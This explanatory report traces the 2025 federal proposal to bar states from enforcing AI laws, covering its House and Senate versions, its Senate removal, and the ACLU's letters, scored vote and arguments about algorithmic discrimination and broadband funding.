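# The ACLU's opposition to the 2025 proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws

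## What was the moratorium, and how did it change before the Senate removed it?

The moratorium was a provision of the 2025 federal budget bill, H.R. 1, that would have stopped states and localities from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence (AI) for ten years. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a nonprofit that litigates and lobbies for civil rights and civil liberties, opposed it that year.

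The proposed moratorium lasted about seven weeks. House Republicans published it on May 11, 2025, and the House passed it on May 22. Senators then rewrote it at least three times before voting 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it from the bill. The wording changed enough that a criticism of one version may not apply to another.

### Preemption and reconciliation

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides state law, and Congress can use that power, called preemption, to displace state rules on a whole subject. Congress has preempted state law on subjects including aviation, copyright, product labeling and medical devices. Each time, as the Brennan Center observed in *Congress Shouldn’t Stop States from Regulating AI* (2025), it wrote federal rules to replace the state ones. The moratorium came with almost no replacement rules. It also banned only enforcement, so states could still have passed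 AI laws but could not have applied them until the ten years ran out.

Republicans put the moratorium into a budget reconciliation bill. Most contested bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, but the law limits debate time on reconciliation bills, so they can pass with a simple majority. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats.

In exchange, the contents have to be budgetary. The Senate enforces this through the Byrd rule, described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025). Two of the rule's tests threatened the moratorium. A provision is out of order if it does not change federal spending, revenue, or the terms on which the government spends or collects money. It is also out of order if its effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its policy content. Any senator can object to such a provision, and if the presiding officer upholds the objection,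 the provision is removed but the rest of the bill remains. Overriding that decision takes 60 votes. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises the presiding officer on the rules, usually reviews the text with Senate staff before it reaches the floor. Many of the changes to the moratorium in June were attempts to get it through her review.

### The House text

The idea dates to May 2024, when Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a "learning period" in which Congress would hold off burdensome new federal and state AI rules. His model was a 1998 law that suspended state taxes on internet access, as Hendrix recounted in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025). Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, picked up the phrase at a hearing in early May 2025. He asked four technology executives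 whether they would support a ten-year learning period for comprehensive state AI regulation, or some other form of preemption. Sam Altman of OpenAI was not sure what a learning period meant but liked the idea of "one federal approach," and the other three agreed.

A few days later Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released the House text. Guthrie told Privacy Daily that the language came from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and members of the House AI Task Force (*House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition*). The text went further than Thierer's proposal by covering state laws already on the books, but less far by putting no limit on new federal rules.

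The committee worked on its part of the bill for 26 hours, from May 13 into May 14. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, proposed an amendment to delete the moratorium. It failed 24 to 29, according to Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability*, which cites the official record, roll call 14. Republicans then sent the text to the Budget Committee in separate party-line votes. Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington, reported instead that the moratorium itself passed 29–24.

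The full House passed H.R. 1, the U.S. Congress' *One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, by 215 to 214 on May 22, as Sullivan reported in *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause* (2025). Section 43201(c), the moratorium, provided that "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce," for ten years from enactment, any law or regulation of its own "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce." Political subdivisions are counties, cities and other local governments. The earlier committee version covered any law "regulating" these technologies and did not mention interstate commerce.

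The bill's definitions were broad. It defined an AI model as a software component that uses AI to turn a defined set of inputs into outputs, and an AI system as "any data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that runs on AI "in whole or in part." Center for American Progress Action, which opposed the moratorium, argues that the word "hardware" would have extended the ban to state and local rules on AI data centers. The bill never mentions data centers, but it mentions zoning and permitting, which are hard to connect with software alone.

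The moratorium's definition of an automated decision system covered any computation based on AI, machine learning, data analytics or statistical modeling, if it produced a "simplified output," such as a score or a recommendation, that would "materially influence or replace human decision making." Because any one of those methods was enough, a tenant-screening score built on ordinary statistics would seem to qualify if landlords relied on it, even if most people wouldn't call it AI.

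The House text then listed what states could still enforce:

- Laws whose "primary purpose and effect" was to help AI along, by removing legal obstacles or by streamlining procedures such as permitting, zoning and procurement.
- Laws that placed no substantive requirement on AI, whether about design, data handling, documentation, liability, taxes or anything else. There were two exceptions to this limit: requirements that federal law imposes, and requirements under a generally applicable law (one that covers conduct whether or not AI is involved, such as a civil rights statute). The general law had to treat AI "in the same manner" as other systems that do comparable work.
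- Fees and bonds, if they were reasonable, based on cost and the same for AI as for comparable systems.
- Any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty.

Inside Global Tech, writing about the committee's version, treated the first three items as separate exceptions and listed none for criminal law. In the passed bill, however, the word "and" joins those three items, so on a literal reading a law had to satisfy all of them. A civil rights statute would have failed the first, because its primary purpose is not the adoption of AI. A court might well have rejected that reading, since it would have left the wording about generally applicable laws with almost no use. A state could also have argued that a general statute does not "regulate" AI. Still, the text was ambiguous, and the first Senate version did not fix that.

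In the bill, the moratorium followed a $500 million grant to the Commerce Department to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. This placement supported the case that the moratorium complied with the Byrd rule, and Obernolte told the committee that the moratorium was needed to "safeguard" the money. Inside Global Tech cautioned that the parliamentarian could still find the moratorium's budget effect merely incidental, which would violate the rule.

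### The Senate makes it a condition of broadband money

Cruz's committee instead attached the ban to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal program that gives states money to extend internet service. The committee's June 5 text, which the advocacy group Transparency Coalition (TCAI) reproduced in *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), added $500 million to BEAD, allowed states to spend BEAD money on AI infrastructure, and barred the Commerce Department from committing any BEAD money to a state that did not comply with the ten-year moratorium. According to Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025), the committee made the change because a condition on a grant looks much more like a budget measure than a bare prohibition does.

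States stood to lose far more than the new $500 million. The June 5 text would have let the Commerce Department take back a state's share of the $42.45 billion it had already committed to the states if that state broke the moratorium, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025).

Even a state that gave up the money might not have escaped the ban. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that the ban applied whether or not a state sought BEAD funds, and that the funding clauses were only a means of enforcing it. The wording supports this, because the sentence that contains the ban forbids any "eligible entity" (in practice, any state or territory) to enforce its AI laws and does not mention accepting money.

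The Senate text also changed the exceptions. It dropped the requirement that a generally applicable law treat AI in the same manner as comparable systems, and it listed "a body of common law," meaning law developed through judges' decisions, as an example of such a law. Those changes helped the states, but the Senate text also removed the exception for criminal penalties, and the later compromise did not restore it.

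The parliamentarian cleared the provision over the weekend of June 21–22, then reopened her review within days because of confusion over how much money was at stake. Cruz published another version on June 25. The Center for American Progress noted that his committee was by then calling the ban a "temporary pause." In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*, Cruz's office described the new money as an "optional" program and promised that a participating state could keep its "tech-neutral" laws, such as consumer protection laws.

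The Senate parliamentarian ruled on Friday, June 27. Senate Democrats announced that the provision could stay in the bill if its conditions applied only to the $500 million the bill added. Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) adds that the text would have to make this clear. A state could then keep its AI laws and its existing broadband grant, and lose only a share of the new fund. Senators could still strike the provision on the floor, which would take four Republican votes if every Democrat agreed.

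### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had opposed the provision from the start of the Senate debate. She wanted to protect laws such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. On June 29, she announced a deal with Cruz that would shorten the moratorium from ten years to five and add new exemptions, The Hill reported in *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban*.

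The amendment, the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, applied only to states that took some of the new $500 million. It also changed an "and" in the list of exceptions to an "or," so that a generally applicable law no longer had to promote AI to be exempt. Its examples of such laws were those on deceptive business practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness.

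The amendment then protected such a law only if it could address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, while reasonably carrying out its broader purpose. The amendment defined neither "undue" nor "disproportionate."

The same evening, Mackenzie Arnold and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, published *The AI Moratorium* (2025), which concluded that the amendment probably failed to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies, and a company could call that disproportionate. Although the amendment lists voice and likeness laws by name, Arnold and Bullock noted that a comma separates the burden test from the last item in the list, which suggests that the test applies to every item and not just the common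 law. They allowed that other readings were possible, but expected extensive litigation either way, because a company facing enforcement could probably sue to block it.

The test also weakened the exemption for laws unrelated to Blackburn's concerns. Earlier Senate drafts had exempted generally applicable laws regardless of how heavily they burdened AI. Arnold and Bullock thought that some data protection and facial recognition laws might now lose their exemption. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, went further in the committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, saying that states, school districts and parents would have to prove that a law did not unduly burden a technology company. The amendment does not assign the burden of proof, so her claim was a prediction about how courts would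 apply it.

On June 30, Cantwell still maintained that all $42.45 billion could be at stake, and Cruz still denied it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). The amendment gave Cantwell some support. If a state took any of the new money and then broke the pause, the Commerce Department could take back "grant funds awarded" to it, and the clause did not limit the penalty to the new fund. In a separate memo, Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded that a court would most likely read the moratorium as covering the whole program. On this reading, a state that declined the new money would have been safe unless, as Cantwell feared, the Commerce Secretary made taking it a condition of approving the state's broadband plan.

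### Withdrawal and vote

The deal lasted less than a day. Blackburn backed out on Monday, June 30, saying that without federal privacy protections the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives," as quoted in FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025). That night Blackburn and Cantwell introduced an amendment to strike the whole provision. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) reports that Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, and Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, joined them.

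Cruz withdrew the compromise. On the Senate floor, Blackburn said Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy and AI-generated impersonation. "But you know who has passed it? It is our states," she added (Brown and O'Brien, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, 2025).

By then the Senate was in an all-night series of votes on amendments to H.R. 1. The vote on Blackburn's amendment, number 2814, began at 4:09 a.m. on July 1 and ended fifteen minutes later at 99 to 1, according to the Senate Press Gallery's floor log, *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025). Cruz voted to strike his own provision, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it. Shortly after noon the Senate passed the bill 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie and Tillis again voting no. H.R. 1 became law on July 4 without the moratorium.

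## What did the ACLU do, and with which allies?

In June 2025 the ACLU backed three letters asking senators to remove the moratorium. It signed the first, on June 12, with 59 other organizations, and sent the other two on its own on June 29 and 30, just before the vote. The June 30 letter was entirely about AI. The June 29 letter argued at length against H.R. 1 as a whole, and most of it concerned immigration enforcement and Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes or disabilities.

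### May: one comment, no letter

The ACLU did not sign an early letter drafted by the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). More than 140 organizations signed it on May 19. The letter was addressed to House Speaker Mike Johnson, Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries and the rest of Congress. It dealt only with the moratorium, which the signers asked Congress to reject. They included teachers' and nurses' unions, arts councils, Mozilla and The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the coalition behind the June 12 letter.

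The ACLU's absence from the May list probably means little. The NAACP, the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and the Electronic Frontier Foundation were also absent, and all four signed with the ACLU three weeks later. The ACLU has not publicly explained its absence.

On May 22, the day the House passed H.R. 1, the ACLU issued a statement objecting to Medicaid cuts of at least $600 billion, the money for detention and deportation, the exclusion of Planned Parenthood from Medicaid, and a ban on abortion coverage in the private insurance marketplace. The ACLU did not mention AI in the statement, although the bill included the moratorium.

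The ACLU's first public objection to the moratorium seems to have come a day later, from Cody Venzke, its senior policy counsel for surveillance, privacy and technology. *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025) collected comments from eight contributors, including Venzke, for the website Tech Policy Press. Venzke wrote that there were important policy reasons for Congress not to pass any moratorium on state AI legislation, but he spent most of his comment on the drafting of the House text, which he called "a confusing, unworkable morass." He asked the Senate to remove the provision and consider it, "if at all," through the ordinary committee process.

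By late May the ACLU had a position on the moratorium, but only its technology specialist was voicing it. In its next coalition letter on H.R. 1, dated June 3, the ACLU and 251 other groups urged Senate leaders to reject the bill over some $150 billion in deportation funding, according to Migrant Insider's *252 Groups Urge Senate to Reject Trump’s “One Big Beautiful Bill”*.

### The coalition letter of June 12

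The ACLU made its first formal request to the Senate on AI through a letter from The Leadership Conference, which has more than 240 member organizations. The ACLU is a member and has a seat on its board. Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025) reported the letter on June 12, a week after the Senate Commerce Committee tied the moratorium to broadband funding.

The signatories to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *The Leadership Conference Letter With 50+ Signatures to U.S. Senate Opposing Ban* came from several kinds of organization:

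- Civil rights groups, including the NAACP, the National Urban League, the League of United Latin American Citizens and Asian Americans Advancing Justice.
- Disability groups: the American Association of People with Disabilities and the Autistic Self Advocacy Network.
- Unions and worker advocates, such as the Communications Workers of America, the Service Employees International Union and the National Domestic Workers Alliance.
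- Consumer groups, among them Public Citizen and the National Consumer Law Center.
- Digital rights groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Access Now and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC).
- Groups that work for wider internet access, such as the Benton Institute for Broadband & Society and the National Digital Inclusion Alliance.

The internet access groups on the list asked senators to remove the moratorium even though the Senate text offered states money for the work these groups promote. But the list had no obviously conservative organization, and removing the moratorium required Republican votes.

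The letter dealt only with AI, and the groups made one request in it, that senators remove the ban on enforcement from H.R. 1 "no matter how it appears." They repeated at the end that senators should remove it completely, "as it cannot be saved through edits." This committed the ACLU to opposing any edited version of the moratorium, including the five-year compromise that Blackburn and Cruz announced 17 days later, on June 29.

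The signers disagreed about what states should do. They acknowledged that many state AI bills were still under debate, "including by signatories to this letter." They could oppose the moratorium together because it would have blocked the bills each of them supported along with the rest.

It is unknown whether the ACLU helped draft the letter or only signed it. The letter's contact person, Jonathan Walter, worked for The Leadership Conference, and the ACLU appears in alphabetical order among the other signatories.

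Demand Progress organized another letter on June 25, this time to the Senate. In *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), which kept the title of the May letter, more than 140 groups told senators that "there is no version of this AI moratorium that makes it acceptable." The Leadership Conference signed again, and the ACLU again did not, although it made the same demand as the signers.

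### The ACLU's own letters, June 29 and 30

At 10 p.m. on Sunday, June 29, the ACLU's national political advocacy department sent senators a letter opposing the whole bill, signed by Mike Zamore, the ACLU's national director of policy and government affairs. The letter, *Vote “NO” on H.R.1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025), lists six objections: Medicaid cuts, immigration detention and deportation, the exclusion of Planned Parenthood, limits on health care for transgender people, the AI moratorium, and restricted access to higher education.

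AI is fifth on the list in the letter and gets one six-sentence paragraph near the end. Higher education also gets one paragraph, while Medicaid and immigration take up several pages. All thirteen footnotes support points about Medicaid or immigration.

In the paragraph on the moratorium, the ACLU still said without qualification that it "should be stripped from the bill in its entirety." But in the letter as a whole, the ACLU asked senators to vote against H.R. 1. Zamore wrote that the ACLU would count the final vote in its ratings of senators "unless all the above problems are addressed." Removing the moratorium would therefore have resolved only one of the ACLU's six objections and left its advice on the bill unchanged.

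On Monday, June 30, Venzke (2025) sent senators a letter about the moratorium alone, asking them to vote yes on Amendment No. 2763, from the Democrats Cantwell and Markey. He told them that "This vote will be scored," separately from the vote on H.R. 1. This gave senators a way to side with the ACLU on AI even if they meant to pass the bill.

The letter seems aimed at Republicans. Venzke noted that 17 Republican governors had written to the Senate against the moratorium, and he named all 17 states. More than half of the Senate's Republicans came from those states, so many of the senators he needed could find their own state on the list.

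Venzke and Zamore also described the broadband funding condition in nearly the same words, each saying that it put states in an "untenable position." The technology staff may well have supplied the paragraph in Zamore's letter.

Neither letter mentions the Blackburn–Cruz compromise. The omission is easy to explain in Zamore's letter, which went out on the evening the deal became public and addressed the text "as released by the Budget Committee." It is more surprising in Venzke's, because other groups writing that day criticized the deal directly. The AFL-CIO (2025), the country's largest federation of unions, asked for the same yes vote on No. 2763 but also told senators that the compromise was "dangerously worse than the original version." Venzke may have finished his letter before reading the deal, or he may have thought he didn't need to mention it because he was asking senators to remove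 the moratorium altogether.

Cantwell and Markey used his letter against the compromise anyway. Their press release, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*, lists quotations as warnings about the "Blackburn-Cruz five-year AI moratorium," starting with the ACLU's. The quoted passage is about the moratorium in general. The ACLU opposed the compromise, because its June 12 position covered every version, but it does not seem to have published any analysis of the new wording.

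### The scored vote

Advocacy groups rate members of Congress by how often they vote the way the group wants. A scored vote is one that a group announces it will count. The group has to announce this before the vote to influence it, because senators can't respond to a rating they don't know about. According to NEA's *Scored Votes* (2026), the National Education Association, a teachers' union, tells members of Congress in writing whenever it will or may score a pending vote, and those votes count more than anything else in their grades.

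The ACLU of New Jersey's *How Your Elected Officials Are Voting on Key Legislation* (2026) explains that the ACLU rates members by the percentage of their scored votes that match its position. The ACLU publishes these ratings so that its supporters can thank their senators or complain to them. The pressure on a senator therefore depends on how much the senator cares about those supporters. Most Democrats would have voted to strike the moratorium without that pressure. A Republican who was about to vote for H.R. 1 was going to disappoint the ACLU on its main concern anyway, and might not have valued one good mark on AI very much.

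The scored vote is better evidence of the ACLU's priorities. The ACLU's *Congressional Scorecard Details Pro- and Anti-Civil Liberties Votes in Congress Since 2025* (2026) lists only seven scored Senate items for all of 2025, including the moratorium vote. That was the Senate's 363rd recorded vote of the year, which was only half over. The ACLU had given AI one paragraph on Sunday, but by Monday it had decided to score senators on the moratorium.

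Venzke had asked for a yes vote on No. 2763, but the ACLU scored the vote on No. 2814. Blackburn proposed No. 2814 and the Senate adopted it, according to the congressional record copied in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025).

The amendment number changed because Blackburn had dropped her deal with Cruz and become a lead sponsor of a new amendment by the end of June 30, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). The U.S. Senate's text of Blackburn and Cantwell's amendment, No. 2814, contains a single instruction, "Strike section 40012," the section containing the moratorium. The Senate seems not to have voted on No. 2763, which had nothing left to strike once No. 2814 passed.

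Before the vote, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2025), an ACLU ally, responded to the change with a second letter, also dated June 30. It asked senators to support No. 2814 by number and said it would score that vote as well. The ACLU may have sent senators a similar update, but it has not published one. Its scorecard, published on February 26, 2026, lists No. 2814 as an amendment the ACLU supported. Since both amendments had the same purpose, the ACLU kept its promise to senators in substance.

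The AI vote's score is nearly useless for telling senators apart, because 99 of them, including Cruz, earned the points. If the seven Senate items count equally, the vote is worth about 14 percentage points to a senator who voted on all seven. Only Tillis has a mark against him on AI, although he took the ACLU's side on H.R. 1 itself.

### After the vote

The ACLU gave the win little publicity that week. After the Senate passed H.R. 1, the ACLU put out a release attacking the bill. Davis Vanguard's *ACLU Criticizes Senate’s Budget Bill for Endangering Civil Rights and Vulnerable Communities* (2025) describes the release at some length, covering Medicaid, Planned Parenthood, higher education and immigration, but reports nothing about AI.

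The amended bill then went back to the House. On July 2 Zamore sent representatives a revised version of his Senate letter, under the same title, the ACLU's *Vote “NO” on H.R.1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025). It listed four objections instead of six, and it dropped the paragraph on AI and the section on health care for transgender people. Most of the rest was unchanged, and the ACLU still urged a no vote and promised to score it. Zamore did not tell representatives that the Senate had resolved one of the ACLU's objections, perhaps because he was urging them to reject the bill. When the House gave final approval on July 3, Deirdre Schifeling, the ACLU's chief political and advocacy officer, called H.R. 1 "the most harmful bill to pass Congress in a generation" in a statement that also did not mention AI.

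In these documents, the moratorium ranks well below Medicaid and immigration in the ACLU's campaign against H.R. 1. The ACLU raised it in letters to senators but not in its press statements on the two House votes, and seems to have put much less effort into rallying the public against it than into lobbying. The scored vote and the separate letter, sent on a day when the ACLU also had a trillion dollars of Medicaid cuts to fight, show that the moratorium still mattered to the organization.

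The ACLU's lobbying of Congress in 2025 went beyond letters. It published totals for the year with its scorecard: 41 briefings, 206 meetings between constituents and congressional offices, 12 lobby days, 54 policy explainers for lawmakers and over 56,000 constituent calls. It did not break these figures down by issue, so it is unclear how much of this work concerned the moratorium.

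## Do the ACLU's arguments against the moratorium hold?

The ACLU had strong grounds for arguing that the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws against discrimination by AI. Every version would have done so in any state it bound, and the moratorium's defenders did not deny it. The ACLU's claim that states had to choose between AI laws and broadband was weaker, because the Senate had largely removed that choice two days before the ACLU's first letter.

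The ACLU's own letters contain only a few sentences of argument about AI. Most of the detail, including every state law named, comes from the coalition letter the ACLU signed on June 12.

### Protection against algorithmic discrimination

Speaking for the ACLU, Venzke told senators that the moratorium would undermine state protections against AI that produces discriminatory outcomes in housing, credit, education and employment. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and its co-signers gave examples, such as tenant-screening software that unfairly recommended rejecting qualified Black and Latino renters. They also listed laws that the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing, including the Colorado AI Act, which broadly regulates the use of AI, and laws in Colorado, Washington and Virginia that require independent testing of facial recognition software, a minimum level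 of accuracy, or both.

Suppose a state lets its police use facial recognition software only if the software has passed an accuracy test. The House text, available in full in the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), would have applied to that rule as follows:

1. The software is an automated decision system. It uses machine learning to pick out similar faces, and its output influences whom the police investigate.
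2. The accuracy requirement regulates that system. If the police bought the software from a company in another state, the system has also entered interstate commerce.
3. The rule does not qualify as a law that helps AI along, since its purpose is to keep inaccurate software out of use.
4. It does not qualify as a generally applicable law either. It imposes a "performance" requirement, which the text mentions by name, and it covers only facial recognition.
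5. The state could therefore have enforced the rule only to the extent that breaking it was a crime.

A state might have argued that telling its own police what to use is not "regulating" AI, and the moratorium's text does not settle whether it is. The state could not have made that argument for a similar rule on private businesses.

The Senate versions, which lack the exception for crimes, lead to the same result for any state they bound. The U.S. Senate text of the Blackburn–Cruz compromise lists several kinds of protected law, but none concerns facial recognition. Under the compromise, however, a state could have kept its testing rule by turning down the new federal money.

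It is harder to say how much protection people would have lost. The coalition pointed to false arrests in Detroit and noted that six of the seven people known to have been misidentified were Black. Seven cases are too few to show how often facial recognition software fails. But the coalition also cited 2019 tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, which found significantly more false matches for Black and East Asian faces than for white ones.

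The ACLU represented Robert Williams, a Michigan man whom Detroit police arrested after software matched security footage to his expired driver's license photo. Detectives had not checked where he was at the time of the crime, according to Gross (2025), in *AI poses threats of discrimination and violations of civil liberties, ACLU says*. Because of the ACLU's lawsuit, Detroit police can no longer go straight from a software match to a witness identification, or seek an arrest warrant based on the match alone.

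The case is good evidence of the harm but weaker evidence for the testing laws. Nathan Freed Wessler, an ACLU lawyer who worked on it, explained that these systems are designed to find similar-looking faces, not to identify anyone. Even software that passed an accuracy test could have produced Williams's photo, and the detectives would still have needed to check it. The rules that now require more of detectives came from a lawsuit, not from a state AI law.

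The moratorium's defenders argued that existing law was already enough. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, and Adam Thierer of R Street made the fullest version of this case. Their *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025) listed civil rights law, consumer protection, product liability and the common law as remedies that would remain. Some of the ACLU's own work fits their argument. It has filed complaints for an autistic job applicant, whom an employer rejected after an AI assessment resembling a clinical test, and for a deaf applicant who got no accommodation in an AI-run video interview. Both rely on federal law, which the moratorium would not have touched.

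But the applicant first has to find out that the discrimination happened. At an ACLU event in July 2025, Venzke said it can be hard to tell whether discrimination took place without knowing what the AI was used for or how it works. General civil rights laws let people complain, but they usually do not require companies to test a system or tell applicants about it. State AI laws can require both, and the moratorium would have blocked those requirements.

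Frazier and Thierer thought states could avoid this problem by writing neutral laws. They suggested that instead of banning AI-driven discrimination in lending, a state could strengthen its anti-discrimination law for "all automated decision-making systems" used in lending. But the moratorium's text also covered automated decision systems, so such a law would probably have been just as vulnerable.

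### Generally applicable laws

The coalition also warned that the moratorium could affect laws that never mention AI. It told senators that the moratorium could inhibit enforcement of state civil rights laws, limit consumers' ability to seek redress, and "completely eliminate consumer privacy laws." The ACLU made this argument only as a signatory and did not discuss generally applicable laws in its own letters.

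The coalition cited David Brody, a civil rights lawyer, who analyzed the House text phrase by phrase in *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech* (2025). He took "enforce" to include private lawsuits, because a state court applies state law when it decides a contract or injury case. He argued that any law "regulates" a system as soon as someone applies the law to it. He read the definition of an automated decision system as covering "any meaningful use of a computer," because nearly all software analyzes data and nearly any useful output influences a human decision. He thought the exceptions would protect almost no law, because a law had to meet all the conditions joined by "and." He concluded that states would have been unable to enforce civil law wherever someone made meaningful use of a computer.

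Brody is most persuasive on the exceptions. He pointed out that a court could not fix them simply by reading "and" as "or." One condition concerns only fees and bonds, so if meeting any one condition were enough, every state AI law without a special fee would be exempt, and the moratorium would do almost nothing.

Brody's reading of the definition is less convincing. The definition covers only processes that issue a "simplified output," such as a score or a recommendation. Brody counted every output except raw binary code as simplified, which makes the word "simplified" meaningless. A court would probably have looked for a narrower reading.

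Frazier and Thierer expected courts to do that. They treated the exceptions as alternatives, so a general law against deceptive practices would still cover AI if it applied equally to comparable software. They also relied on the presumption against preemption, under which courts assume that Congress has not displaced the states' traditional powers unless it clearly meant to. However, they did not address the "and," and they acknowledged that lawyers dispute whether the presumption applies when Congress preempts state law expressly. Although they had assured readers that general laws would survive, they also acknowledged that it was unclear whether the moratorium covered general laws with only incidental effects on AI.

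Even if courts had accepted their reading, the moratorium could still have blocked some laws that treat AI and people alike. The House text compared AI with other "models and systems," but AI often replaces a person. A fair lending law might treat a scoring program exactly as it treats a human loan officer and still fail the test, because a loan officer is not a model or a system. Opponents raised this problem in *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, an unsigned memo on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, but the memo's examples are less convincing. In one, a self-driving car could ignore a school-zone speed limit because software chose the speed, which a court would have been unlikely to allow.

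Gabriel Weil also concluded in Lawfare that neither House version appeared to support the claimed exemption for generally applicable law. The Senate's later versions dropped the comparison with other software and fixed the "and."

The compromise's ban on any "undue or disproportionate burden" reopened the dispute. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the new wording as a clarification of an exemption that had always existed. It argued that the more likely abuse was for states to "contort" the exemption to regulate AI under another name. The AFL-CIO, by contrast, warned in a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee that even long-standing common law would give way if it burdened technology companies too much.

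Both were guessing how judges would apply undefined words. For example, a general ban on hiring methods with discriminatory results might cost a company more to follow if it uses complex software than if it uses human recruiters. It is unclear from the text whether that would make the burden disproportionate. Bullock, writing later about similar proposals, found very little agreement among experts on what "generally applicable" means, except that such a law should not single out AI.

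The coalition was therefore right that the moratorium "could" frustrate general laws. It went too far in predicting that the moratorium would completely eliminate consumer privacy laws, since that would happen only if courts accepted Brody's reading at nearly every step. Frazier and Thierer noted that California's main privacy law covers businesses based on their revenue and use of data, whatever technology they use. They expected most of the law to survive, apart from any provisions that targeted AI.

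If Brody was right, though, federal law would have left large gaps. There is no comprehensive federal privacy law, and he noted that most states, unlike the federal government, prohibit stores from discriminating against women. He also predicted five to ten years of litigation over the ten-year moratorium, even if courts eventually narrowed it. Companies would also have had a good chance of being allowed to sue. Arnold and Bullock cited *Morales v. Trans World Airlines*, a 1992 Supreme Court case, as an example of courts allowing private parties to sue over a similarly worded ban on state airline rules.

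### AI laws or broadband

In both of its own letters, the ACLU told senators that the broadband condition forced states to choose between regulating AI and connecting underserved communities. The coalition had called this a "false choice" on June 12, when the whole BEAD program was at stake. But the Senate changed the text before the ACLU sent its first letter on June 29. Under the revised text, a state could keep its AI laws and its existing grant by refusing a share of the new $500 million.

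Refusing would have cost states little. Cantwell calculated in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the new fund was about 1.2 percent the size of BEAD. The bill reserved $25 million of the new fund for negotiating bulk contracts for AI infrastructure. If the government had divided the rest equally among the 50 states, each would have received $9.5 million, while Utah's existing BEAD grant was $317 million.

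Taking the money was risky because a state that then broke the moratorium could have lost its existing grant too. If the states had split the new money equally, Utah would have risked about $33 of existing money for every new dollar. Arnold and Bullock wrote in one commentary that the penalty clearly and unambiguously applied to existing grants, a firmer conclusion than in their memo, *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (2025).

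Cruz's office eventually took nearly the same view. On June 25 a spokesperson said the provision applied "only to the unobligated $500M," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025). By June 30 the office was saying that states could lose BEAD funding only if they took the extra money, Broadband Breakfast reported. A state unsure which of its laws the moratorium covered would have had good reason to turn down the extra money. The ACLU could have made this point to senators, but it described a choice between AI laws and broadband as a whole.

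In her memo, Cantwell made the broader claim that even states refusing the new money would be subject to the moratorium. She based this on the June 25 text, arguing that it would have barred Utah from passing any of its $317 million to internet providers until the state certified that it was following the moratorium. The Center for American Progress read that text similarly in *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions* (2025). Its update, however, acknowledged that the June 27 text had addressed nearly every such problem, leaving some doubt about one phrase in the funding clause.

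The remaining objection rested on distrust of the Commerce Department. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had praised the bill for creating "a single national standard for AI," which an optional program could do only if every state joined. The Center for American Progress noted that his department had already revoked its approval of three states' final broadband plans. These are reasons to worry about how officials would have used the law, but they do not show that the final text compelled states to take the money.

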